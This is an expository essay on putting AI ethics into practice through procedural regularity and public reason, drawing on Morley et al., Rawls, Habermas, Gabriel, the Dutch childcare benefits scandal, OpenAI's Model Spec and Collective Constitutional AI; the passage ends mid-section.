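# Procedural regularity and public reason as a basis for putting AI ethics into practice across societies

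## The proposal and the two ideas behind it

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence, along with the practical work of companies, governments and professional bodies that try to act on the answers. Over the past decade these organisations have published many statements of principle, most of which call for AI systems to be fair, transparent, safe, accountable and respectful of privacy. Putting the principles into practice has proved harder than writing them. In *Ethics as a Service* (2021), Morley, Elhalal and colleagues argued that a company should follow the same procedure each time and give reasons for its decisions that it can defend in public, instead of looking for one inflexible standard that fits every case. They called the first idea procedural regularity, which comes from work by computer scientists and lawyers on automated decisions, and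 the second public reason, which comes from political philosophy.

### Vague principles and ill-fitting tools

By 2021 an inventory by the research organisation AlgorithmWatch listed more than 160 documents of AI ethics guidance. Their contents largely reduce to five principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (avoid harm), autonomy, justice, and explicability (make systems intelligible and make someone answerable for them). A developer building software to screen job applicants can read "justice" on such a list and still not know whether the software should pass men and women at the same rate, make mistakes about them at the same rate, or do neither. Morley and colleagues compare the principles to a constitution, which is useful even though regulating medical appliances takes more specific law, and AI ethics lacked that more specific layer.

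Many people have tried to put AI ethics into practice with translational tools: checklists, metrics, software libraries and methods that turn an ethical principle into something a developer can do or measure. One example is the framework from Digital Catapult, a British organisation that works with start-ups and employed several of the people who co-wrote the 2021 proposal. The framework starts from the five principles, restates them as seven plainer instructions, such as "Know and manage the risks", breaks those into questions for the developer, and ends with software such as Python libraries that check data for bias.

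Morley and others had already surveyed the available tools and concluded that almost all of them failed in one of two ways. A tool that is too flexible lets a company pick whichever reading of a principle suits it. This invites ethics washing, using the appearance of ethical practice to avoid changing conduct or to delay regulation, and fairwashing, producing an explanation or audit result that makes an unfair system look fair. A tool that is too strict imposes one reading from above, even though people may disagree about the right reading and one that suits a hospital may be wrong for a school. Making a tool stricter or looser does not help much, because correcting one failure leads to the other.

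Morley and colleagues have other criticisms of both sorts of tool. Tools set standards for AI systems, but hardly anyone has tested whether using a tool changes anything. Many tools identify problems, such as a biased dataset, but give developers little help with fixing them. Developers also tend to treat a tool as a one-off test to pass and then forget.

That diagnosis is now five years old, and practice has changed. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of people who build AI. In the studies from before 2022, practitioners had little familiarity with software for measuring fairness. In those from 2023 onwards, they often use and adapt it, and some firms have made ethics checklists mandatory. But both of the old faults remain. In a 2023 study that the review describes, many practitioners ran every fairness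 metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify their model with the ones they picked. Tools also still fit badly with particular products, industries and workflows. Because 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, the review is a good guide to what practitioners do and struggle with, but it offers little evidence on whether the tools make systems fairer.

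A shortage of tools is not the explanation. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) counted 938 entries in July 2025 in the catalogue kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Many of the tools address transparency, fairness and robustness, but few address security or environmental sustainability. The count does not show whether any of them work.

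Other recent papers repeat the 2021 diagnosis more than they test it. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes toolkits as either too general or too rigid, but cites Morley and colleagues among its sources for the point. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports little evidence that the published frameworks have changed how anyone designs AI systems, and relies on a 2019 article for this claim.

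### The three commitments

Morley and colleagues respond by holding the procedure constant and letting its results vary. A company that adopts their proposal takes on three commitments:

1. It justifies all its design decisions by a set of common principles. It agrees these through an inclusive discussion with the individuals and groups whom its products are likely to affect, directly or indirectly, and with representatives of the environment. It reviews the principles periodically, for instance every year.
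2. It follows a set, repeatable procedure to define each principle and translate it into technical standards. The standards should reach a level of ethical justifiability and environmental sustainability that is acceptable in the particular context.
3. It keeps appropriate oversight in place at three stages. Validation means checking that the company is building the right system, and verification means checking that it is building the system in the right way. Evaluation comes after release, and means checking that the system still works as it should or finding out what to revise.

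Suppose a company makes software that flags urgent cases for a hospital, and later makes software that flags suspected cheating for a school. For each product, it consults the people affected, defines "harm", sets error limits and records its reasons, in that order. It may well decide that a missed emergency is much worse than a false alarm at the hospital, while at the school a false accusation may be worse than a missed cheat. The two standards would then be opposite, but an outsider could still check that the company followed every step for both products. Morley and colleagues compare this with privacy engineering, which aims for acceptable levels of privacy by systematic and repeatable means, without assuming that the means will be the same in each case. They expect some of the resulting decisions to be imperfect, and ask that the company be able to defend them in public.

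Validation is probably the easiest stage to skip. The OECD catalogue includes 24 trust marks, schemes that certify an AI system as trustworthy, and Papademas and colleagues found that these concentrate on testing and monitoring, with far less on planning, design and the collection of data. (The catalogue labels its testing stage "Verify & Validate". In the sense used here, validation starts much earlier, when the company can still decide to build something else.)

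If the developers alone run the procedure, they can adjust it to suit themselves, and it becomes another means of ethics washing. Morley and colleagues accept this, so they divide responsibility between the company and an independent board, on the model of a cloud computing service.

### Procedural regularity

The 2021 proposal takes both of its central terms from earlier work and does little to define them. One of them, procedural regularity, comes from *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), which discusses computer systems that approve loans, select taxpayers for audit or grant visas. The paper defines procedural regularity as the decision-maker following an announced set of rules and applying it in the same way to every case. A decision subject, meaning a person about whom such a system makes or informs a decision, can then know that she went through the same procedure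 as everyone else and that nobody designed it to disadvantage her in particular.

Procedural regularity is much older than computers. In American law it is part of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Kroll and colleagues trace it to *Marchant v. Pennsylvania Railroad*, an 1894 case in which the Supreme Court found that the plaintiff had received due process because her rights had been decided under general laws that applied to everyone in her position, rather than a law made to affect her individually. The Administrative Procedure Act similarly sets procedural requirements for federal agencies.

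A rule can be general in form, though, and still aim at one person. If a tax agency's formula gives extra weight to a certain postal code, gender and month of birth, that may be enough to single out an individual. So it matters when the agency wrote the formula, as well as how it worded it. For a computer system, Kroll and colleagues break the requirement into four properties:

- The same policy or rule produced every decision.
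- The decision-maker fully specified the policy, and recorded it reliably, before knowing who the particular decision subjects would be.
- The policy and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
- If a decision needs a random input, no interested party controls that input.

The last property matters for lotteries, such as the one the United States uses to allocate some of its visas. An official could follow the announced rule on every draw and still favor a friend by rerunning the draw until the friend's name comes up.

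"Announced" does not have to mean published in full. A tax agency that disclosed exactly which signs trigger an audit would help tax cheats. Kroll and colleagues propose using cryptography in such cases. A cryptographic commitment (unrelated to the three commitments above) is a short published code that fixes a digital document at a given time without revealing it, so that anyone can detect later changes. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

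Morley and colleagues stretch the concept considerably. In the original, regularity is a property of individual decisions, such as whether a particular rule produced a particular refusal. In the 2021 proposal, it is a property of a company's design process, such as whether the company went through the same steps when it decided what "fair" would mean for a particular product. A company can have one kind of regularity without the other. It may design a system carefully and then let its staff override the results, or it may arrive at a rule haphazardly and apply it consistently. A reviewer can check a decision by rerunning the computation, but a design meeting can't be rerun, so checking the design process depends on records and on people willing to question them.

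The second of the four properties carries over best to design, where it would require a company to commit to a definition of fairness before seeing how its model scores. The practitioners who ran every metric and then picked among them did the reverse.

### Public reason and reasonable pluralism

A company can follow its procedure exactly and still have a bad rule. Political philosophers have a test for rules, which they originally developed to explain how the same laws can rightly bind people who disagree about religion, morality and the good life.

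Such disagreement does not always come from ignorance or selfishness. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls regarded conflicting but reasonable doctrines as the normal result of free institutions. He used the phrase "the fact of reasonable pluralism" for this lasting disagreement about values and knowledge among people who reason in good faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists the causes he gave for it. Evidence is often complex and conflicting, people weigh the same considerations differently, concepts have unclear boundaries, and people's differing experiences affect their judgments. All four apply to the question of what makes a lending model fair.

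Public reason is the requirement that rules binding everyone be justifiable by considerations that all reasonable people could accept, despite their deeper disagreements. The philosopher Jonathan Quong describes it as justifiability to each person "by reference to some common point of view". This is weaker than consent, since nobody needs to have actually agreed to the rule. It also requires more than truth, and the best-known illustration is in Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007). Even if the Pope had a direct line to God's will, it would not follow that anyone may coerce atheists on grounds drawn from Catholic doctrine. The atheists would be mistaken, but their objection would still count. Estlund calls the view that being right gives someone authority over others the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" One could ask the same of a data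 scientist who is sure, perhaps correctly, that she has found the right measure of fairness.

Some objections do not count against a principle. A person who believes that his race has a right to rule others will reject any principle of equality, but Estlund sees no reason why that should defeat the principle. Every version of the theory therefore depends heavily on what "reasonable" means. For Rawls, reasonable people propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do, and they accept that honest reasoning leads to lasting disagreement. Critics have objected that this definition builds in too much of the answer.

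Rawls and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also disagree about where the shared considerations come from. Rawls specifies their content as a family of liberal conceptions of justice, each with a list of basic rights, a special priority for those rights, and measures to ensure that everyone has the means to use them. Habermas supplies rules for a discussion and leaves the content to the participants. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if the norm were generally followed. The discussion must be open to all, allow anyone to raise a point or challenge how the agenda is set, and continue until the participants reach consensus.

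The first of the three commitments is closer to Habermas, since the principles come out of a discussion with the people affected. His standard is demanding for a company with a release date. The questions in Digital Catapult's framework draw explicitly on his work.

It is also doubtful whether public reason applies to companies at all. Rawls confines it to what he calls the public political forum, which consists of judges, government officials and candidates for office, and says it "does not apply to the background culture" of civil society. A software company is part of that background culture. Morley and colleagues rely on Binns, whose *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017) extends the idea to anyone who uses algorithms to make decisions about people. Binns has some support from other philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some apply public reason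 wherever one party coerces another, and Gerald Gaus applies it to all of social morality. Critics object that both positions reach too far into private life. Binns allows that elected governments may have to meet a stricter standard than firms. A strict Rawlsian could want public reason in a parliament's debate on AI law but not in a company's design meeting. The case for extending it to companies looks strongest where a company's decision affects someone much as an official's would, as with housing or credit.

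### Why the proposal needs both

Accountability connects the two ideas. Binns adopts a definition from the literature on public administration, in which one party is accountable to another if it must justify its conduct to them and may face a sanction if they find the justification inadequate. His example is a bank whose automated system turns down a loan application. The customer demands a justification, and the bank describes how the system works and why it is appropriate. If the customer rejects this justification, the bank may have to reconsider or face a penalty.

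The bank owes the customer both an explanation of how the result came about and a justification of why it is acceptable. Binns notes that some online lenders have looked at how fast applicants scroll through the website and whether they use capital letters correctly. A bank could truthfully tell a customer that her misuse of capital letters lowered her score, which would explain the refusal without justifying it. Public reason offers a standard for the justification that neither the bank nor the customer sets alone.

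Suppose that the bank fixes its rule about capital letters in advance, records it, and applies it identically to every applicant. The procedure is perfectly regular, but an applicant with dyslexia still has a complaint that consistency does not answer. Kroll and colleagues concede that regularity does not guarantee good policy, and that whether a procedure rests on sound reasoning is a separate problem. Now suppose instead that the bank adopts a rule based on repayment history, which every reasonable applicant could accept, and publishes its reasons, but its staff quietly approve their friends. The rule passes the test of public reason, but the rejected applicants cannot find out that it was never applied to them.

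Procedural regularity and public reason each cover a failure that the other misses, and their order depends on the task. When someone reviews a system already in use, regularity comes first. Kroll and colleagues observe that if nobody can establish that a particular algorithm made a decision, there is no point in verifying that algorithm's other properties. In design, public reason comes first, because a rule isn't worth committing to until the company has justified it.

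A decision process can be procedurally regular without fully satisfying public reason. A tax agency can keep its audit criteria secret and still prove that it applied them consistently, but it would find it harder to justify them to a taxpayer who is not allowed to see them. It could justify the goals of the audit and the need for secrecy, and perhaps show the criteria to an overseer on her behalf, but public reason seems to require more than that.

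Even together, the two ideas may not be enough. Estlund points out that a coin flip is a perfectly fair procedure, but nobody would accept it in place of an election. He thinks people want a procedure that is fair and also has some tendency to get things right. A jury's verdict binds even when the jury is mistaken, partly because trials convict the guilty more reliably than chance would. The three commitments need similar evidence that companies which keep them build better systems. Morley and colleagues did not have that evidence in 2021. They wrote that it was "yet to be seen" whether their scheme works in practice, and reported only that Digital Catapult was trying out part of it. After reviewing later studies of industry practice, Deng and colleagues urge regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance, a recommendation that also weighs against treating the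 three commitments as a form to fill in.

Some results should also be off limits to any procedure, however inclusive the discussion or faithful the record. Rawls asks, rhetorically, what reasons could justify slavery, or denying women the vote, to the people subjected to it, as free and equal citizens. A requirement that holds whatever the procedure's result, such as a ban on a certain use of AI, is a substantive limit, and someone has to set it before the procedure begins.

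## What a procedure can settle and what must be fixed beforehand

A company that adopts the three commitments has to decide which questions it will put to the procedure. The makers of the hospital software could ask patients and doctors how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. They could also ask whether the software should give foreign patients lower priority, and some groups might answer yes. Most people would want to exclude that question. Explaining why is harder, because the procedure's appeal was that nobody would impose an answer.

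### From disagreement to procedure

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues for settling values by a fair process. The paper is about value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. Gabriel asks whose values those should be and rejects two ways of avoiding the question.

One approach is to have the system learn values from people, by imitating a moral expert or by inferring goals from a large record of human conduct. Somebody still has to choose the expert, or decide whose conduct to record and whether to exclude sociopaths. People are also sometimes wrong, so a record of what they do isn't enough to establish what they ought to do.

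The other is to find the correct moral theory and build it in. Gabriel doubts that any existing theory is the whole truth, but his argument doesn't rest on that doubt. Given reasonable pluralism, even someone who found the true theory probably could not convince everyone else of it by evidence and argument. Estlund's question to the expert, "what makes you boss?", would apply to her too. If she built the theory into powerful systems anyway, she would be imposing her values on people who disagree in good faith, and Gabriel thinks this could end in domination.

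The argument from disagreement to procedure then runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable people disagree about values, and will go on disagreeing.
2. Whoever sets the values of a powerful system imposes them on some of these people, and so owes them a justification that they can accept.
3. "My values are the true ones" is not such a justification, because the people who disagree have no way of seeing that it is so.
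4. People who disagree about values may still agree that a particular way of choosing among them is fair.
5. A fair process may therefore supply the missing justification.

Gabriel considers three kinds of process. The first is to look for principles that people already share, though for different reasons. The second is to combine people's actual views by voting or discussion. The third is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment about which principles people would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil would probably insist on safety and rule out uses of AI that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they would want opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A philosopher can reach these conclusions by reasoning alone, so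 even within the argument for fair process, some answers are available before anyone votes or holds a discussion.

Gabriel developed the argument with the philosopher Geoff Keeling in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They object to two popular accounts of what AI should be aligned with. The first is that a system should follow human intentions, and the second is that it should be "helpful, honest and harmless". Gabriel and Keeling argue that both are incomplete, because neither gives enough guidance to systems that work in many domains and affect several parties at once. They also argue that both have the wrong kind of justification, because neither gives enough weight to the need to justify a system to the people it affects.

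An AI assistant that screens tenants exactly as a landlord intends is aligned by the standard of intentions, but a rejected applicant has still received no reason she could accept. Requiring the assistant to be "harmless" does take her into account, but someone has to decide whether losing a flat counts as a harm. If the developer decides this alone, she still has no reason she could accept. The complaint about justification therefore seems more serious than the one about incompleteness, because a developer can't answer it by writing a longer document.

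Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI systems with whatever principles fair processes produce. Their proposal depends on the fourth step of their argument, the claim that people who disagree about values can agree on what is fair.

### Choosing the procedure

People disagree about procedures as well. Gabriel accepts that a vote on AI principles would need prior decisions about the voting method, the forum, and whether to represent individuals or states, and that this raises "the prospect of regress".

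A small example shows how the regress can start. Suppose that equal numbers of doctors, patients and managers vote on three rules for how the hospital software ranks cases: A, by risk of death; B, by expected benefit from treatment; and C, by time already spent waiting. Doctors prefer A, then B, then C. Patients prefer B, then C, then A. Managers prefer C, then A, then B. Two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each rule loses to one of the others.

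If the chair holds a vote between A and B and then puts the winner against C, the result is C. If she starts with B against C, the result is A, and if she starts with A against C, it is B. She can therefore get any rule she likes by choosing the order. The meeting could vote on the order instead, but anyone who can see where each order leads will rank the orders as they ranked the rules, and the deadlock returns. The French mathematician Condorcet found such cycles in the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow and others later proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking can satisfy all of a short list of mild conditions.

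Giving everyone one vote is itself a choice. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that starts from Gabriel's 2020 paper, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. A patient who may die if the software misses her presumably has a stronger claim than a manager who wants a shorter queue. Someone has to decide whether to count everyone equally or give more weight to stronger claims, and this is the sort of value judgement that the procedure was supposed to settle.

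The regress is a problem, but I don't think it is fatal. People often accept losing an election held under rules they would not have picked.

The regress must stop, though, at a commitment that no procedure has produced. Gabriel's argument stops at the conviction that people are free and equal. Anyone who rejects that conviction, such as the man in Estlund's example who believes his race should rule, will find no answer to his objection in the procedure.

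A procedure therefore can't be left to settle its own preconditions. Suppose the participants in the hospital discussion voted to exclude disabled patients from all later discussions. The excluded patients would have no reason to respect the later results, and arguably none to respect that vote either. Who counts, whether anyone may silence a participant, and whether the losers may raise a question again all need to be fixed in advance.

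### Whether a democratic process can fill the gap

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine how much a democratic process could contribute. They compare democratic approaches, in which the people affected decide how a system should behave, with "epistocratic" ones, which defer to moral theories or experts. People are uncertain about what is right, whether there is a single right answer, and how anyone would know it. This uncertainty leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap. Supporters of democracy hope to fill it with the political justification that the rules bind you because you had a say in them.

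On Steingrüber and Baum's account, someone who knew for certain what an AI system ought to do, and could show it, would be justified in building that into the system. Estlund would disagree, since he holds that being right does not give anyone authority over others. If moral knowledge improved, Steingrüber and Baum's case for democracy would weaken as the uncertainty shrank, while Estlund's would hold for as long as reasonable people still objected.

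One argument for democratic approaches is that they give better answers, and its best-known support is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter independently has a 60 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, a majority of three voters is right about 65 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98 percent. But if each voter has a 40 percent chance, the majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time. The theorem supports majority voting only when voters are better than chance and do not simply copy one another. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem could also apply to a panel of experts. They also point out that it presupposes a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that began from doubt about whether there is one.

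Other arguments object to rule by experts regardless of its results. One says that it gives experts illegitimate authority over everyone else, and another that it lets some people illegitimately coerce others through AI. Steingrüber and Baum find the coercion argument more promising, but it succeeds only if at least four conditions hold: the way a system is aligned can coerce its users, this coercion is illegitimate, a democratic process can make it legitimate, and experts cannot make it legitimate by other means.

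The claim about coercion seems doubtful when a chatbot refuses a request and the user can open a rival chatbot. It seems much more plausible for a benefits system that claimants cannot avoid, or for a market with a single supplier. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and suggest combining the two, with safeguards against monopoly.

A company can't avoid the choice by pointing to its training methods. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, criticise three of these: collecting moral judgements from crowds, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it on a written list of principles. They argue that none gives a model's controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques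 for putting values into a system, and that either experts or the public could supply those values. This is fair, but the company must still decide whose values to use.

### A bad rule and a regular procedure

During much of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent claims for childcare benefits, a means-tested daycare subsidy. According to Cofone's *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, an essay for the legal blog Balkinization, the system gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims but had no information about why the system had given a particular score. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair.

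The authority may not have been regular in the strict sense, because a self-learning algorithm can change its criteria between one claim and the next, which would conflict with the requirement that the same rule produce every decision. But suppose the authority had frozen the algorithm, recorded it before any claims arrived, and kept everything needed to reproduce each score. Every family with two nationalities would then have received the same extra points, calculated in the same way, and could have confirmed this, but they would still have been under suspicion because of their nationality.

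Procedural regularity would have helped in one way, by making a bad rule easier to expose. When the rule is properly recorded, a reviewer can rerun the scores with a different nationality on a claim and see what changes. The civil servants had no means of doing this. Their step in the procedure may have looked like a safeguard from outside, but they were given no reasons to assess.

A vote would not necessarily have protected the families either, since people with dual nationality are a minority. A ban on using nationality as a sign of fraud would have protected them without requiring them to win an argument first, provided that the authority obeyed it. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of data on claimants' dual nationality. The law already contained a limit, but enforcement came years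 too late. A substantive limit therefore needs a procedure that detects breaches in time to stop them. *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* (Blokker, 2026) places the affair within a wider mismatch between rapid technological change and existing law and human rights guarantees.

### What agreement on a process leaves open

An AI system can still turn out badly even if a fair process has arrived at good principles. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) explains this with a framework from economics for what goes wrong when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. LaCroix treats the AI system as the agent and finds three sources of misalignment. The objective given to the system may not capture what people want. People may be unable to observe or check what the system does.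 And the principals, who include developers, users and everyone affected, may want conflicting things. Reducing one of these problems does not necessarily reduce the others.

An inclusive discussion mainly addresses conflict among principals, and a system can still go wrong when they agree. Suppose everyone at a hospital agrees that the software should flag the patients in most urgent need. The developers have no direct measure of need, so they train the software on past emergency admissions, and it learns to flag the kinds of patients doctors used to admit. If doctors tended to overlook some group of patients, the software will too, and unless someone can examine its results closely, people's agreement on the goal will keep them from noticing the fault. LaCroix gives the real example of predictive policing, where developers use biased arrest records as a stand-in for crime, and the communities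 most affected are the least able to get the model corrected.

LaCroix still sees a role for process. He argues that institutions have to manage misalignment continuously, and that affected communities must be able to contest both a system's purpose and how it is evaluated. If he is right, the periodic review and the three stages of oversight in the 2021 proposal matter at least as much as the opening discussion.

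A system can also work well and still lack legitimacy. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the word in a sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among people subject to power that it is exercised rightfully. His main example is social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules. Meta responded by creating the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews content decisions and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such a body can make a platform's content moderation more legitimate, but that good procedure cannot justify the platform's power to moderate or substitute for "public authorship".

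This counts against any version of the three commitments that a company runs entirely by itself. Abiri distinguishes thin legality, which means published, stable and consistently applied rules, from thick legality, which adds public authorship, reasons the audience can understand, and a way to contest decisions. Procedural regularity is close to thin legality, and a bad rule can satisfy it, as the Dutch example suggests. Thick legality gives people some means of getting such a rule changed.

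Legitimacy in Abiri's sense differs from public reason. People may accept an unjust system out of habit, or reject one they have good reason to accept. Public distrust of a system is therefore more a warning sign than proof that its rules are unjustified.

### Fixed limits with procedure inside them

The objections to procedure point to a mixed arrangement, in which a few substantive limits hold whatever anyone decides and a procedure settles the rest. They do not justify returning to the single inflexible standard, because the argument from disagreement still applies to most questions.

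Morley and colleagues usefully compare ethical principles to a constitution. Many constitutions protect certain rights from change by an ordinary majority, but the 2021 proposal protects no principle in this way, since all are open to periodic review. Morley and colleagues call for a way to shut down a system that breaches the principles, but they do not specify who would decide to stop developing a harmful one. A fuller version of the analogy would add a short list of limits that the annual review cannot change.

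A fixed limit only needs a line that people can defend and check. Morley and colleagues also say that one algorithm can be fairer than another but that calling it fair in absolute terms makes no sense, just as an object can be faster than another but not fast in absolute terms. This seems to count against fixed limits, but roads have speed limits without an absolute standard of what is fast. Some limits, such as a ban on scoring people by nationality, do not involve a scale at all.

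Human rights are the most obvious source of such limits. Gabriel notes that negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support but only rule things out, while positive rights, such as a right to health care, give designers more to aim at but have less support. This suggests that negative rights should set the limits and the procedure should decide how far a system serves positive ones. How widely societies share even the negative rights is a separate question. Human rights doctrine also developed mainly around the relationship between states and individuals, so someone has to work out what it requires of a company's software.

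Fixed limits can entrench moral errors. Past societies accepted serious injustices as normal, and Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present, which a long list of permanent rules would do. But a discussion among people alive today could repeat the same errors, so the warning is a reason to keep the limits few and allow changes through a slow and demanding process, not to abandon limits altogether. Gabriel also goes beyond procedure in a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, arguing that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to an AI system, it must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote substantively fair outcomes.

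OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, is an example of a mixed arrangement. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, support people's ability to act for themselves, and show care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change on the grounds that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

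The revision also retired a good deal of detailed guidance, but most of it was about style, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The firm safety boundaries remain, so OpenAI is not replacing rules with judgement across the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions philosophically and practically similar. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show what the Spec requires in difficult cases. That would be a serious fault in a substantive limit, because people mostly need guidance on cases close to it.

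A mixed structure like the Spec's also leaves open who should draw the line. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and intent is one of the two standards that Gabriel and Keeling consider badly justified. The value of care does require models to attend to the circumstances of the people affected. But OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, so Abiri's question about the right to set them remains. He would place important rules in institutions whose authority the public already recognises, which for the most serious limits would usually mean legislation.

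### Sorting the questions

These considerations can help decide whether fixed limits or the procedure should settle a question: how severe the harm could be, whether it could be reversed, how much reasonable people disagree, and how easily an interested party could capture the procedure.

Severity and reversibility matter because a procedure improves by correcting its mistakes. If the hospital software words its alerts badly, the company can ask the nurses and change the wording next week. A family that the state has wrongly accused of fraud may get its money back, but not the years it spent under suspicion. When a mistake is both grave and permanent, review comes too late for the people it harmed, and a rigid rule is worth its inconvenience. Morley and colleagues suggest making governance proportional to the risk of a technology in its context. Extra oversight is a sensible response to most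 risks, but some questions are better settled beforehand than left open to review.

Deep disagreement is a reason to settle a question by procedure, because a fixed limit on a contested matter imposes one reasonable view on people who hold another. For example, doctors and patients can reasonably disagree about how to balance false alarms against missed emergencies, and the right balance may differ between wards. But the number of people who oppose a limit is a poor measure of how deep the disagreement is. Even if most voters wanted the software to give foreign patients lower priority, they would still need a reason that those patients could accept as equals.

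Capture is most likely when whoever runs the procedure stands to gain from the result. A company that asks whether it may sell its patients' data can choose whom to invite, how to word the question and, as in the voting example, the order of the options. It would be safer to prohibit the sale or let someone else decide. Companies can also capture limits, by lobbying for a loophole or for a requirement that only they can meet. But a legislature debates a limit in public and passes it once, whereas a company may run its procedure dozens of times with few outsiders watching.

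These considerations sometimes conflict. Letting software recommend withdrawing treatment from a dying patient could cause grave and irreversible harm, which favours a limit, but reasonable people disagree deeply about whether to allow it, which favours a procedure. The best available answer may be a temporary ban on using software for this purpose until a body with public authority has considered it. NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, and such a halt could give a legislature time to decide which uses to allow. A temporary ban should come with a review date, because some profiling may catch real fraud and some medical software may spare patients pain.

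## Agreeing common principles with the people affected

A company that wants to agree its principles with the people it affects has to decide who those people are, how to find them, what to ask them, how to combine their answers, how far the result binds the company, and when to ask again. Whoever makes these decisions can influence the principles, even if others write them.

### Discourse ethics and the start-up

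The demand for an inclusive discussion comes from Habermas's discourse ethics, which Morley and colleagues describe as an attempt to establish values and ethical truths through open discourse. Habermas starts from the rules people accept when they argue. Someone who tries to convince her neighbour by argument rather than threats or tricks accepts that the neighbour may answer back, that neither of them may exclude a third person with something relevant to say, and that the better argument should win. She could not argue against these rules without relying on them. Habermas uses them to derive his test for a norm, which is that everyone concerned must be able to accept it.

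A well-meaning person cannot run this test alone, because she may be wrong about what other people care about. A hospital manager might assume that patients dislike false alarms because of the wasted trip, until a patient tells him that she stopped answering the phone after three of them. The discussion also has to differ from bargaining, in which the party with the least to lose by walking away gets the better deal. A company that can release its product whatever the participants think has that advantage. No real meeting follows Habermas's rules completely, so they are most useful as a checklist of faults, such as people left out, topics closed to discussion, pressure and lack of time.

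Digital Catapult tried to make this usable for small companies. Its ethics board consulted digital ethicists and other experts, and it worked out seven instructions from existing documents and from talking to AI practitioners and people affected by AI systems:

- Say plainly what good the product will do.
- Think through how the business model affects people.
- Find out what could go wrong and keep it under control.
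- Handle data with care.
- Communicate openly, in language that people can follow.
- Support diversity, equality and inclusion.
- Deserve people's trust.

The questions that draw on Habermas come under these. One is who or what might benefit from the product, counting groups, society and the environment as well as individual users. Others are whether the training data suits the intended use, whether the product might damage anyone's rights and liberties, and whether outsiders have an easy way to raise concerns. A start-up discusses the questions with members of the ethics board at validation, verification and evaluation.

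When the theory is turned into a questionnaire, most of the people affected are no longer consulted. The start-up's staff answer the questions, with the board to press them, and they discuss patients or job applicants without talking to them. Five people in a small office may well notice problems this way that they would have missed, and it takes them little effort. But it is closer to the manager's guess about false alarms than to the patient's correction. Under the full 2021 proposal, companies should go further and treat the people affected as "real interlocutors" who can change the design.

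### Whom to include and how to find them

The people affected by the hospital software include patients, nurses, doctors, and those who wait longer when the software moves someone else up the queue. A general chatbot may affect most people in the world.

Users are the easiest people to reach. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) reports that Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 users of its Claude models in 159 countries within a week. But a landlord's AI assistant may turn down a tenant who has never used it, and a survey of users, however large, would miss her.

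Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project began in 2023, sought principles for a model from the public, not only from users. It builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model learns by judging answers against them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They chose American adults as their public, partly because several of the team were based in the United States, and recruited 1,002 people who matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. The survey firm's tools did not let them match by race.

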